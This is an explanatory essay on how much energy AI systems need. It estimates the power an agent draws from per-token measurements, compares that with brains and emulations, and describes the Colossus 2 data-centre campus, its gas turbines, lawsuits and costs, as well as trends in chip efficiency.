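In 2023 the neuroscientists Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan took an argument like Krauss's further. They noted that computers are orders of magnitude less energy-efficient than brains, and argued that a superintelligence would have to outdo a large population of cooperating people rather than one person, because human achievements come from societies. Multiplying these two factors, they concluded that a superintelligence would probably need orders of magnitude more energy than highly industrialised countries have available. They therefore thought such a system highly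 unlikely in the foreseeable future on current computer architectures, but suggested hardware modelled on biology as a possible solution.

Progress since then has weakened Stiefel and Coggan's argument. By late 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that had been open for decades and finishing software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. They ran on the kind of hardware that Stiefel and Coggan thought inadequate, and all the world's AI data centres together averaged 18 gigawatts in 2025, about half a percent of the world's electricity. These systems cannot outdo a whole society, which is what Stiefel and Coggan meant by superintelligence, so the forecast has not failed yet. But if machine intelligence needed as much energy as their reasoning implies, AI systems should have needed far more power to reach these abilities.

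The weak step is the assumption, which Sandberg had already criticised in Krauss, that a machine needs as much computation as the brain to do the brain's work. He expected AI built from scratch to use "different, potentially very compressed and fast, processes", and language models fit that description. He thought emulation would be useful only if people could not find another way to build AI, or if they wanted to copy existing brains for their own sake.

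Stiefel and Coggan's arithmetic does hold up well for emulations. A million emulated people at 14 megawatts each would draw 14 terawatts, about four times the world's electricity use. A million minds that each ran at 10^15 FLOP/s and drew one kilowatt would need one gigawatt.

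## One AI agent running in a data centre

Unlike emulations, AI agents already work in data centres, and researchers can measure the energy they use. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. An agent running alone on a two-GPU server draws about 1.4 kilowatts. An agent that shares its hardware with other users and does one person's daily work probably averages between 10 and a few hundred watts. The range is wide because agents mostly reread text they have already processed, and estimates of the energy this takes differ by a factor of ten or more.

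### How a model reads and writes

A language model handles each request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole input at once, which is efficient because each time the chips fetch a weight (a number fixed by training) from memory, they can apply it to thousands of tokens. During decoding, it writes its reply one token at a time, and the chips have to fetch the weights again for every token.

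A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, ran one such model, Qwen3.8-27B, on a server with two Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. Handling one request at a time, it wrote about 48 tokens a second. The GPUs read all the weights for each token, so they read at least 2.6 terabytes a second. Memory speed limited the pace, and lowering each GPU's power limit from 600 watts to 400 did not slow the model.

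Decoding also depends on the context, which is everything the model has read and written so far in the session. When a model first processes a token, it computes a set of numbers for that token, which the server stores in the KV cache. The model uses the stored numbers for every earlier token to write each new one. This avoids processing old text again, but the chips still have to fetch the cache's contents for each token they write.

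Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, derived a formula for these costs by counting operations and memory accesses. They fitted it to measurements of 13 models on H100 chips, and its average error is 12%. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion weights, their coefficients give the joules per request as

E = 0.018 × n + w × (0.025 + 0.000034 × L)

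where n is the number of new input tokens, w is the number of tokens written, and L is the average length of the context during writing.

The median request to the coding agent in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, has 68,000 input tokens, of which 63,000 are already in the cache. The agent replies with 247 tokens. By the formula, the 5,000 new input tokens use 89 joules. Each written token uses about 2.35 joules, nearly all of it to fetch the cached context, so the reply uses 580 joules. The whole request uses 669 joules, or 0.19 watt-hours. Without the cache, it would use 1,788 joules. A request with the 5,000 new tokens and no history would use 138 joules.

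### Many sessions on one server

One of the most capable models occupies perhaps 8 to 16 H100 chips, which draw 5.6 to 11.2 kilowatts at 700 watts each. An operator needs that many chips to hold the weights and generate text quickly, but one session doesn't use all their capacity. Once the chips have fetched a weight, they can apply it to the next token of many sessions for little extra energy. Operators therefore process many sessions in the same step (batching) and start a new request as soon as an old one finishes. If the chips handle 100 sessions at once, each session's share is 56 to 112 watts.

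Luo and colleagues measured how a server's energy use per token changes with load by sending it ordinary chat prompts at increasing rates. At one request per second, the whole server drew 1,185 watts and wrote 401 tokens a second, or 3 joules per token. At 16 requests per second, it worked on about 20 sessions in parallel. Its power rose by 16%, to 1,375 watts, or about 69 watts per session, while its output rose to 1,494 tokens a second, or 0.92 joules per token. Handling one request at a time had taken 30 joules per token, 32 times as much as at 16 requests per second.

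These measurements can also be used to check η, the efficiency in the power formula. A model that uses all its weights for every token does roughly two operations per weight, so each of the 20 sessions wrote its 75 tokens a second using about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, 250 times less than a brain-equivalent. Dividing this rate by 69 watts gives about 6 × 10^10 FLOP per joule, which is close to the value implied by Ostrovsky's chatbot figures and far below Sharma's 10^12. Counting the operations for reading the prompts would raise the result somewhat.

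The size of the KV cache limits how many sessions can share a chip. In Llama 3.1 8B, each token of context adds about 131 kilobytes to the cache, so a 68,000-token agent session needs 8.9 gigabytes. The weights take 16 of an H100's 80 gigabytes. The remaining 64 gigabytes could hold nearly 500 chats of 1,000 tokens, but only seven of the agent sessions.

An agent also pauses while its tools run. When Luo and colleagues ran a single coding agent on their server, the two GPUs' power draw fell from about 800 watts to 150 whenever the agent ran a shell command or a test. The whole server still averaged 1,406 watts because its processors and fans kept working. The agent used 58 joules per token written, 63 times as much as the busy server. On shared hardware, other people's sessions fill these pauses.

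### Energy per prompt and per task

The best evidence from a commercial service comes from Google. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, recorded the power of the machines behind the Gemini assistant and divided the energy by the number of prompts. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours. Of that, 0.14 watt-hours went to the accelerators, 0.06 to the processors and memory of their host computers, 0.02 to spare machines kept idle in case of a surge in traffic, and 0.02 to cooling and power conversion. The figure leaves out training, the internet connection and the user's device.

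The same researchers got a much lower figure, 0.10 watt-hours, when they included only the accelerators, and only in the 10% of data centres that used the least energy per prompt. Their median is also a poor measure of heavy use. They ranked Google's models by average energy per prompt and took the average for whichever model served the middle prompt, so a small number of very long requests would hardly change it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has given a figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query, without explaining what it includes.

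Agents use more energy per request than chatbots do. Our World in Data quotes IEA estimates from 2026 of 1.1 watt-hours for a standard request to an agent and about 50 watt-hours for a request that involves reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Both estimates cover only the energy used by the GPUs.

Studies of whole tasks differ even more. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software bugs for agents to fix. The lone agent in Luo and colleagues' experiment used an average of 2,989 kilojoules (830 watt-hours) per bug on 50 of them. Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live the Librarian!*, ran a single agent on the full set with a model of the same size and measured 57 kilojoules (16 watt-hours) per bug, a 52-fold difference.

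Luo's agent wrote roughly 51,000 tokens per task and Cho's wrote 15,400, which explains a factor of about 3.3 in the gap. Another factor of about 1.8 comes from Luo's team measuring the whole server, in which the GPUs used only 56% of the power, while Cho's team counted only the GPU's power above its idle level. The remaining factor of about nine probably comes from the faster memory of the B200 chip that Cho's team used, their 8-bit weights, and the time Luo's server spent waiting for tools.

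| | What the figure counts | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Median Copilot agent request, calculated for an 8-billion-weight model | One GPU | 0.19 Wh |
| Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | Whole data centre, including idle machines | 0.24 Wh |
| Agent request with reasoning, IEA estimate | GPUs | about 50 Wh |
| One coding task, 27-billion-weight model on a B200 | GPU, above idle | 16 Wh |
| One coding task, 27-billion-weight model with its own server | Whole server, including waits for tools | 830 Wh |

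*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) compares 86 models whose weights anyone can download, on seven benchmarks and six kinds of hardware. The tests sent enough requests to keep every server full and recorded only GPU energy. On the same hardware, the less efficient models used 3 to 10 times as much energy per written token as the more efficient ones. One model with 235 billion weights used roughly 3 joules per token. Better models did not always use more energy. A Gemma model that did not reason before answering scored 79.5 on average, using a 27th of the energy of a Granite model that reasoned and scored 77.6.

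### A working day in tokens

Calculating a working agent's power from these figures requires knowing how many tokens a day's work takes. A 2026 model of the electricity AI would need to do much of the world's work assumes about 10 million tokens per eight-hour workday. The initial assumption was 140 million, but it was lowered after data became available on agents that built dashboards and financial models for analysts. Eight hours' worth of that work took perhaps 7 to 30 million tokens, estimated from its cost and the price per token.

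*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The main sessions used 993 million tokens, or about 20 million per working day. Because the engineer and the agent worked together, this doesn't show exactly how many tokens replace a day of human work, but it suggests that 10 million is the right order of magnitude.

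At 1 joule per token, 10 million tokens take 10 megajoules, or 2.8 kilowatt-hours. Over eight hours, that averages about 350 watts.

One joule per token is a crude average, because different kinds of token use very different amounts of energy. In the engineer's records, 94.8% of tokens were cached context that the model was rereading, 4.9% were new input, and only 0.36% were written by the model. With the same mix, a day of 10 million tokens would have about 9.5 million cached tokens, 490,000 new input tokens and 36,500 written tokens.

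Cho and colleagues estimated the energy for each type of token by fitting each call's energy to its numbers of new, cached and written tokens. On a B200, their 27-billion-weight model used 34 millijoules per new input token, 2 per cached token and 3,512 per written token. A model that uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for each token needed 6.4, 0.5 and 660 millijoules. At these rates, a 10-million-token day would take 164 kilojoules on the first model and 32 on the second, an average of about 6 watts and 1 watt over eight hours.

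Vartziotis and colleagues reached a far higher figure for the engineer's own work. They could not measure Anthropic's hardware, so they estimated its energy use with two models. EcoLogits, an existing open-source tool, counts output tokens but not input, and gives 10 kilowatt-hours for the ten weeks. Their own model adds the energy of fetching cached context and gives 248 kilowatt-hours, with a range of 105 to 585 depending on the unknown size of the Claude models. The 248 kilowatt-hour estimate averages 0.9 joules per token, close to the flat assumption of 1 joule.

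| Basis for the energy per token | What it covers | Energy for 10 million tokens | Average over 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35-billion-weight model, 3 billion in use per token, measured | GPU, above idle | 9 Wh | 1 W |
| 27-billion-weight model, measured | GPU, above idle | 46 Wh | 6 W |
| Claude models, EcoLogits | Whole data centre, written tokens only | 99 Wh | 12 W |
| Claude models, cached context included | Whole data centre | 2.5 kWh | 310 W |
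| Flat 1 joule per token | Round assumption | 2.8 kWh | 350 W |

Cho's team found that written tokens account for most of an agent's energy use, while Vartziotis's team attributed about 90% of it to fetching cached context. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the chips fetch the context each time they write a token. The energy used for fetching therefore depends on the length of the context multiplied by the number of tokens written, as the formula for Llama 3.1 8B shows. A fit that assumes a fixed energy per token of each type can't represent that product, and will attribute most of the fetching energy to the written tokens. The totals still differ, and Vartziotis and colleagues concede that their result is at or near the high end of the plausible range. They modelled cached context using tests on requests of about 1,000 tokens, but the engineer's requests often exceeded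 100,000.

Cho's measurements come from small models and leave out most of the equipment. Adding the rest of the server, cooling and power conversion roughly doubles the 6 watts to 12. If energy rises in proportion to the weights in use, a model that uses 200 billion weights per token would need about 90 watts. Longer contexts would raise this estimate. Batching would lower it, because Cho's method counts all the energy the GPU uses during a call as that call's own, which is accurate only when calls run one at a time. For an agent running on one of the largest models, 100 watts is a reasonable central guess, and the true figure could easily be three times higher or lower.

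All these averages describe an agent that does one person's daily work and is idle or waiting for its tools most of the time. It would write its 36,500 tokens in about eight minutes at the 75 tokens a second that each session received on Luo's busy server. An agent that wrote at that speed for the full eight hours would produce 60 times as many tokens, and at Cho's rates for the 27-billion-weight model its GPU would draw about 340 watts instead of 6. Estimates of an agent's power therefore depend heavily on whether "working all day" means matching a person's output or writing without pause.

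### Compared with a person

A human body runs on about 100 watts, five times as much as its brain alone. A full day is a fairer comparison, because people also need energy when they aren't working. Over 24 hours, the body uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours and the brain uses 0.48. At the central guess of 100 watts, the agent uses 0.8 kilowatt-hours in an eight-hour day, which is more than the brain and a third as much as the body. At 1 joule per token, the agent's day of work uses slightly more than the body.

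People use far more energy than their bodies do. The world's 20 terawatts of primary energy use comes to about 2.5 kilowatts for each of its 8.1 billion people, or 59 kilowatt-hours a day, including heating, transport, industry and everything else. The agent's 2.8 kilowatt-hours is less than 5% of that. Electricity use alone averages about 17 kilowatt-hours a day per person in the European Union, or roughly 700 watts, and about twice that in the United States, according to Our World in Data. The coding agent with a server to itself therefore drew about as much power as the average American's share of the country's electricity use.

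Giving a person's job to an agent would not save 59 kilowatt-hours a day, because the person would still need food, heating and transport. The agent's electricity would mostly add to the total. Agents do need much less power than emulations would. The 14 megawatts that one emulated brain might draw would run 40,000 agents at 350 watts each.

### What raises and lowers an agent's power

Reasoning raises an agent's energy use the most directly, because the model generates more text. Yang and Armour compared 44 pairs of configurations that differed only in whether reasoning was on. Turning it on multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the median score by 4.5 points. Eight of the 44 pairs scored lower with reasoning on, partly because some models reached their token limit before giving an answer.

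A model also uses more energy per token as its answer gets longer. In four models that Yang and Armour allowed to write up to 128,000 tokens, the last stretch of an answer took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy per token as the first. By then each session's cache had grown so much that the server could run only about a fifth to a third as many sessions at once, but its GPUs drew nearly as much power. Luo and colleagues found no such increase when requests ran one at a time. In their tests, reasoning used more energy almost entirely because it produced 21% to 75% more tokens.

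Longer reasoning makes a model more accurate, but past a certain length it yields fewer correct answers per joule. Using published test scores and their own formula, Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues calculated that a model with 1.7 billion weights improved from 3% to 46% on competition mathematics when its answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to 12,000, while the energy per answer rose 25-fold. The number of correct answers per joule peaked at about 4,000 tokens. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports a similar pattern in tests on H100 and H200 chips. The largest reasoning allowance gave the highest accuracy for every model and benchmark, but never the most correct answers per joule.

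Larger models also use more energy per token. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) gives theoretical estimates for short prompts, in which the energy per written token rises in proportion to the number of weights and reaches 0.37 joules at 120 billion. When Vartziotis and colleagues recalculated the engineer's ten weeks as if a single model had done everything, Anthropic's large Opus model needed ten times the energy of its small Haiku model. That calculation assumes both models would finish the work in the same number of steps, but a small model that failed and had to try again would lose some of its advantage.

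Better chips reduce energy use, but by different amounts for each type of token. Cho and colleagues ran the same model on an A100 from 2020 and a B200 from 2024. Energy fell by a factor of 4.7 for new input and 2.5 for cached tokens, but only 1.5 for written tokens, which account for most of an agent's energy in their measurements. In Yang and Armour's tests, storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 cut GPU energy by about 27%, with almost no change in scores.

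Software has brought larger savings. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. A gain of that size probably won't repeat every year. Because of how Google defines the median, moving most prompts to a smaller model would also lower it, even if demanding users used as much energy as before.

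Much of the energy that agents could save would come from shorter contexts and less repetition. Over a long session, the cached text behind each of the engineer's requests grew from 70,000 tokens to 372,000. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting a new session for every task would have cut the energy by up to 61%, provided the agent never had to look up information dropped from its context. HyperAgent, a system of several agents, processed 12% fewer tokens per task than a single agent but used 2.5 times the energy, because its agents kept writing out the same code for one another. Cho and colleagues added an agent that keeps a record of earlier searches and responds with short references, which cut the energy use of two multi-agent systems by 11% to 30% without lowering their success rate.

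Using more tokens per workday could outweigh all of these savings. Analysis and programming are relatively easy to divide into steps and check, but work that needs more judgement may take many more attempts. In benchmark tests, some agents have needed allowances of tens of millions of tokens for tasks that take people a few hours. If a day's work took 140 million tokens, an agent using 1 joule per token would average 4.9 kilowatts. Returning to 350 watts would take a 14-fold gain in efficiency, or about eight years of improvement at 40% a year.

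## A gigawatt campus: Colossus 2

An agent that shares its hardware may draw only a few hundred watts, but companies install that hardware in campuses that draw as much electricity as a city. The largest in operation is Colossus 2, on the border between Memphis, Tennessee, and Southaven, Mississippi. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, began building it in 2025. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026 and now runs the site through a unit called SpaceXAI, which trains the chatbot Grok there. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use it.

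In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first, at 946 megawatts of IT power. By early November the New Carlisle campus had overtaken it at 1,037 megawatts, but the figure for Colossus 2 dated from June. Epoch AI then raised its estimate to 1,246 megawatts after images from 28 October showed three buildings in operation (Winer 2026, *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI*). Cooling and conversion losses bring the total to about 1,680 megawatts, compared with an average of about 800 for the city of San Diego.

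Epoch AI often infers IT power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Colossus 2, that range is roughly 890 to 1,740 megawatts, so New Carlisle could still be the larger site. Musk wrote on 6 December that Colossus 2 would roughly double within about 30 days, which would take it to 2.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI projects 1,776 megawatts for the first quarter of 2027.

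### From the turbine to the chip

Most data centres buy their electricity from a utility, but Colossus 2 generates most of its own because the grid could not deliver enough on the company's schedule (Gaffney 2026, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*). Natural gas turbines at a plant in Southaven, Mississippi, send electricity across the state line to Memphis. By July 2026 state regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines there, with a combined capacity of about 1,775 megawatts. Small turbines turn a little over a third of the gas's energy into electricity, so supplying 1,680 megawatts would burn gas at a rate of nearly 5 gigawatts.

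The grid supplies much less. The Memphis utility provides under 160 megawatts to the company's two campuses in the area, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). In August the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, approved a further supply of more than 100 megawatts. Musk wrote in late November that a new 500-kilovolt connection to the TVA would add almost a gigawatt, but Voltgrid News found no TVA statement confirming this.

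Power lines use such high voltages to keep the current down, because the heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current. At 500 kilovolts, a gigawatt takes about 1,150 amps in each of a line's three conductors. At 415 volts, a common supply voltage in server halls, it would take about 1.4 million amps. Transformers therefore lower the voltage in stages as the electricity nears the servers, and further converters bring it below one volt at the chip. Each stage loses some energy as heat.

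When a company trains a model, tens of thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, so the site's power demand can jump or drop within seconds. Turbines cannot adjust that fast, so batteries between the power plant and the computers handle the changes. SpaceX is installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries at Colossus 2, according to *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel, 2026). Fully charged, they could run the whole site at 1,680 megawatts for three and a half hours.

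SpaceX has disclosed that the first cluster has about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors and about 210 megawatts of computing power, or 1.9 kilowatts per processor. The GPU itself uses 1.0 to 1.2 kilowatts of that, and the other parts of the server use the rest. Nvidia sells most of these processors in racks of 72. At 1.9 kilowatts per processor, a rack draws about 137 kilowatts, as much as about 110 average American homes.

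Fans cannot remove that much heat from a single rack, so a liquid flows through metal plates pressed against the chips and carries the heat outdoors. Epoch AI has identified air-cooled chillers and dry coolers at Colossus 2. The chillers are refrigeration machines, and 121 of them could support the first 200 megawatts. Later buildings use dry coolers, in which fans blow outside air over pipes carrying the liquid. Evaporating water would take less electricity than either, but removing 1,246 megawatts of heat that way would use about 45 million litres of water a day. Cooling with air instead contributes to the site's high overhead of about 430 megawatts, a PUE of 1.35.

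### Chips, cost and building time

By June 2026 Colossus 2 held about 440,000 processors with the computing power of 1.1 million H100 chips. Epoch AI put the capital cost at $35.8 billion, or $38 million per megawatt of IT power. By October its computing power had reached that of 1.475 million H100s. If the mix of chips and the cost per megawatt stayed the same, by then the site held about 580,000 processors and had cost about $47 billion.

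Nearly all of that money buys computing hardware rather than land, buildings or power supply. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an early draft of the filing put the cost of the first two clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry's usual figure. The $2.7 million must leave out the chips, since it is only 7% of Epoch AI's estimate.

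SpaceX stated in the published filing that it brought the first cluster online in 91 days, against about two years for a typical 100-megawatt data centre. The 91 days probably cover only the later stages of the work. Satellite images show that workers began clearing land at the end of February 2025, and Epoch AI dates the first cluster's operation to 19 October, nearly eight months later. IT power rose from 239 megawatts on 19 October to 490 in April 2026, 946 in June and 1,246 in October, a fivefold increase in a year.

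New buildings take less time to build than the first. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that MiniHard took about five months and that Gun Range will take about four. Harress (2026) reports in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* that Musk has said Gun Range would start operating by the end of November and a third building, Spam, in December. At this pace, SpaceX often starts building before it has settled where a site's power will come from.

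### The dispute over the turbines

The turbines let SpaceX avoid waiting for the grid but led to a legal dispute over air pollution. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines needed no air permits because each sat on a trailer and would stay less than 12 months. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026. It counted at least 27 turbines, with a capacity of at least 495 megawatts, and alleged that they could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. Three months later, regulators had counted 69 turbines.

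The US Justice Department sided with xAI, arguing that shutting off the power for Colossus 2 would threaten AI innovation and national security. On 19 October the court refused the department's request to end the case. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss it (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Brown ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources of pollution and that the state regulator's opinion did not bind the court. The decision lets the lawsuit continue but does not stop the turbines.

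In November, Mississippi's permit board upheld SpaceX's permit for 41 permanent turbines, according to Ireland (2026) in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*. The turbines would supply about 1.2 gigawatts, or roughly 70% of the site's present total. For the rest, SpaceX would still need its temporary turbines, more permits or a much larger grid connection, and each new building increases the shortfall.

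Neighbours also object to the noise, which Gaffney compares to a plane that takes off and never leaves. The company's $7 million sound wall has had little effect. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises* describes a proposed class action in which residents argue that the plant lowers the value of their homes. SpaceX is trying to buy hundreds of nearby houses, partly to settle complaints and to house construction workers.

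### Why a gigawatt in one place is hard to get

The 1.68 gigawatts that Colossus 2 needs is about 0.05% of the electricity the world generates, but it is difficult to deliver that much to one place, at all hours, within months. Before a utility connects a large customer, its engineers must check that the power stations, lines and substations can carry the extra load even on the days of highest demand. If they cannot, someone has to pay for new equipment and wait for it. Customers queue for these studies, and developers of new power stations wait in a separate queue. SpaceX can put up a data hall in five months, while researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from its request for a connection to its first day of operation.

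Companies can skip much of the wait by generating their own power, but large gas turbines are hard to get. Data centre developers plan 177 gigawatts of gas capacity for their own use, according to Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), and utilities and other grid suppliers are building another 200 gigawatts of fossil-fuelled plants. Three manufacturers make most of the world's large gas turbines. By the end of 2025, one of them, GE Vernova, had sold most of its production through 2028. It planned to make about 20 gigawatts of turbines a year, and at that rate it would need nearly nine years to supply the developers' plans alone. Trailer-mounted turbines are easier to get, but they are small and use more gas per unit of electricity.

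Local opposition is harder to overcome with money. In March 2026, 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area, according to a Gallup poll quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. The share who told the Pew Research Center that data centres are mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in the summer. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

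Some of the opposition is about money. Entergy, a utility in the southern United States, had promised that Meta would cover the cost of powering its data centre in Louisiana. Harress reports that in October an Entergy executive conceded that ordinary customers could have to pay part of the roughly $20 billion bill, even if Meta stays for the full 20 years of its contract. SpaceX's whole development in Southaven is expected to create 100 jobs.

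Southaven's plant kept growing through a year of lawsuits. A developer blocked by a vote in one town can also build in another, but it loses time by moving, and the remaining sites may have weaker grids. SpaceX now proposes a 6-gigawatt campus called Colossus 3 in Cochise County, Arizona, where the state's attorney general has asked the county to delay its vote, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). Some companies want to put their computers in orbit instead.

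### Is power a cost, a delay or a ceiling?

Epoch AI argues in *Is Almost Everyone Wrong About America's AI Power Problem?* that power adds cost and delay to AI projects more than it limits them. The figures for Colossus 2 fit this view. Each megawatt of IT power costs $38 million to install, or $7.6 million a year if the equipment lasts five years. With a PUE of 1.35 and a price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for that megawatt costs about $0.95 million a year, or 11% of the combined annual cost of equipment and electricity. Tripling the price of electricity would raise that combined cost by only 22%.

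Gaffney quotes an estimate by Cleanview, an energy-data firm, that an AI data centre earns $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. A year's delay therefore loses more than ten times what a year's electricity costs, which explains why a company would buy inefficient turbines and accept a lawsuit. SpaceX has invested nearly $3 billion in gas turbines, according to Gizmodo's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Nearly $3 Billion Investment in Gas Turbines*. A gigawatt of capacity could earn that much in about four months.

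Fines would not change the calculation much either, and they would hurt far less than an order to switch off the turbines. The NAACP seeks penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If a court counted one violation per day for each of the 27 turbines in the complaint, a year of maximum fines would total about $1.2 billion, roughly a tenth of a gigawatt's annual revenue.

Grid upgrades look just as affordable. SpaceX offers to pay $3.6 billion for them in Arizona. That is $0.6 million per megawatt of the proposed campus, or less than 2% of what the computers would cost.

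The argument is weaker where money cannot shorten the wait. A judge can order a plant to close, a county can refuse a project at any price, and turbine makers need years to expand their factories. Knuhtsen and colleagues count more than 9 gigawatts of SpaceX data centres on the way, but only a little over 8 gigawatts of power under Musk's control. SpaceX wants to add about 13 gigawatts of data centres in 2027. One company found a gigawatt quickly, but a dozen might not be able to do so at once, since they would compete for the same turbines, transformers and electricians. So far the evidence favours Epoch AI because AI sites have kept growing, though powering them has cost their owners money and led to pollution and lawsuits.

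Stargate is a second test. In January 2025 OpenAI, the investment company SoftBank and the software company Oracle announced that they would spend $500 billion on AI data centres over four years, and the plan came to mean 10 gigawatts of capacity. Its first campus, in Abilene, Texas, had about 824 megawatts of IT power in November 2026, the third-largest total in the world. Almost half of the four years had passed by then, and the campus had 8% of the planned 10 gigawatts, or about 11% if that figure includes cooling and other overhead.

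Smaller Stargate sites would add to the total, and a far larger one is under construction in New Mexico. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that this campus will have the computing power of 5.1 million H100s at the end of 2028, three and a half times what Colossus 2 had in October 2026. It would draw about 1,750 megawatts of IT power and, together with Abilene, supply between a quarter and a third of the plan. To reach 10 gigawatts by January 2029, the end of the four-year plan, Stargate would have to double its power capacity every seven or eight months from Abilene's present level. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months, but its power has doubled more slowly.

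### What one gigawatt could run

One gigawatt of IT power, a little less than Colossus 2 has, would sustain about 10^21 FLOP/s at the optimistic efficiency of 10^12 FLOP per joule. The number of minds this could support depends on the kind of mind. The table uses the range of brain estimates from Carlsmith's report and the power figures for emulations and agents from the previous two sections.

| Kind of mind | Requirement for each | Number on 1 GW |
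|---|---|---|
| Brain-equivalent, low estimate | 10^13 FLOP/s | 100 million |
| Brain-equivalent, central estimate | 10^15 FLOP/s | 1 million |
| Brain-equivalent, high estimate | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10,000 |
| AI agent doing one person's work | 350 W | about 3 million |
| Emulated human brain | 10 to 50 MW | 20 to 100 |

The smallest and largest answers differ by a factor of 5 million. Disagreement about the brain accounts for a factor of 10,000 between the first row and the third, and the rest comes from the different work that the machines do.

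An emulation whose chips draw 14 megawatts uses 14,000 times as much power as a brain-equivalent, which draws 1 kilowatt. This gap is the product of three differences. The emulation performs about 600 times as many operations, because it copies the brain's biology as well as its function. It runs on a chip's general-purpose circuits, which deliver about a fifth of the operations per joule assumed for the brain-equivalent. It also needs more than four times as many chips to store its synapse data as to do its arithmetic. Power for the equipment around the chips would widen the gap further.

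The memory at Colossus 2 provides a check on the table's range that doesn't depend on any estimate of power. The 440,000 processors installed by June 2026 have about 115 petabytes of fast memory. An emulation needs 2 petabytes in the central case, so the site could have held about 57. If every synapse had to be kept, at 3.5 petabytes per brain, it could have held about 33. Both numbers fall within the table's range.

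The power figure for agents is based on energy per token, not on an estimate of the brain, so their lower power isn't evidence that they compute less than a brain. If each agent used 100 watts, the central guess for a large model, a gigawatt would run 10 million agents instead of 3 million. If a day's work took 140 million tokens instead of 10 million, the 3 million would fall to about 200,000.

Agents can also work all night, so at 2.8 kilowatt-hours per working day, a gigawatt would power about 8.6 million days of human work every 24 hours, three for each agent. A real site would complete less because its owner also uses the chips for training. At Colossus 2, the chips train the next version of Grok.

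Hardware costs vary as widely as power use. At $38 million per megawatt, an agent's share of the campus would cost about $13,000, a brain-equivalent's about $38,000, and an emulation's between $380 million and $1.9 billion. A company that wanted digital workers would therefore have little reason to emulate people, even if it were able to.

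## The world's AI chips: efficiency and total power rising together

More efficient chips let a gigawatt campus run more minds, but they reduce the world's total power use only if the amount of computing grows more slowly than the chips improve. Through most of the 2010s, computing in data centres grew about as fast as efficiency. AI computing has grown much faster, and the electricity used by AI-focused data centres rose by half in 2025.

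### The years when electricity use stood still

Eric Masanet, Jonathan Koomey and other researchers estimated in 2020 that computing in the world's data centres grew about 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use grew by only 6%. The energy used per unit of computing must have fallen by about 20% a year, to about a sixth of its 2010 level.

Before that standstill, data-centre electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, and the industry responded by concentrating on efficiency, Koomey and Masanet write in *Understanding AI Energy Use*. Growth slowed over the next five years and then almost stopped. Koomey and Masanet see the beginnings of the same pattern in AI, where companies at first bought whatever hardware they could get and started to care about efficiency when shortages began to hold them back.

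Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, argues that operators cannot repeat the energy savings of the 2010s. Many of those savings came from moving work out of companies' own server rooms, where machines often sat idle, into large cloud data centres that kept them busier and cooled them better. AI companies start in modern facilities, so they cannot save energy by making the same move. Better cooling could not make up the difference, since it offers only a one-time saving.

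Mytton is probably right about the reserve, but demand has changed more than efficiency has. In the 2010s, efficiency had to keep up with computing that grew by about 26% a year, whereas AI computing is growing several times as fast.

### Koomey's law and its slowing

Koomey's law is the observation that the number of computations a computer can do per joule doubles at regular intervals. Before 2000, efficiency at peak output doubled about every 1.6 years, or 54% a year. Since then it has doubled every 2.6 years, or 31% a year. Over a decade, the earlier rate multiplies efficiency by 76 and the later rate by 14.

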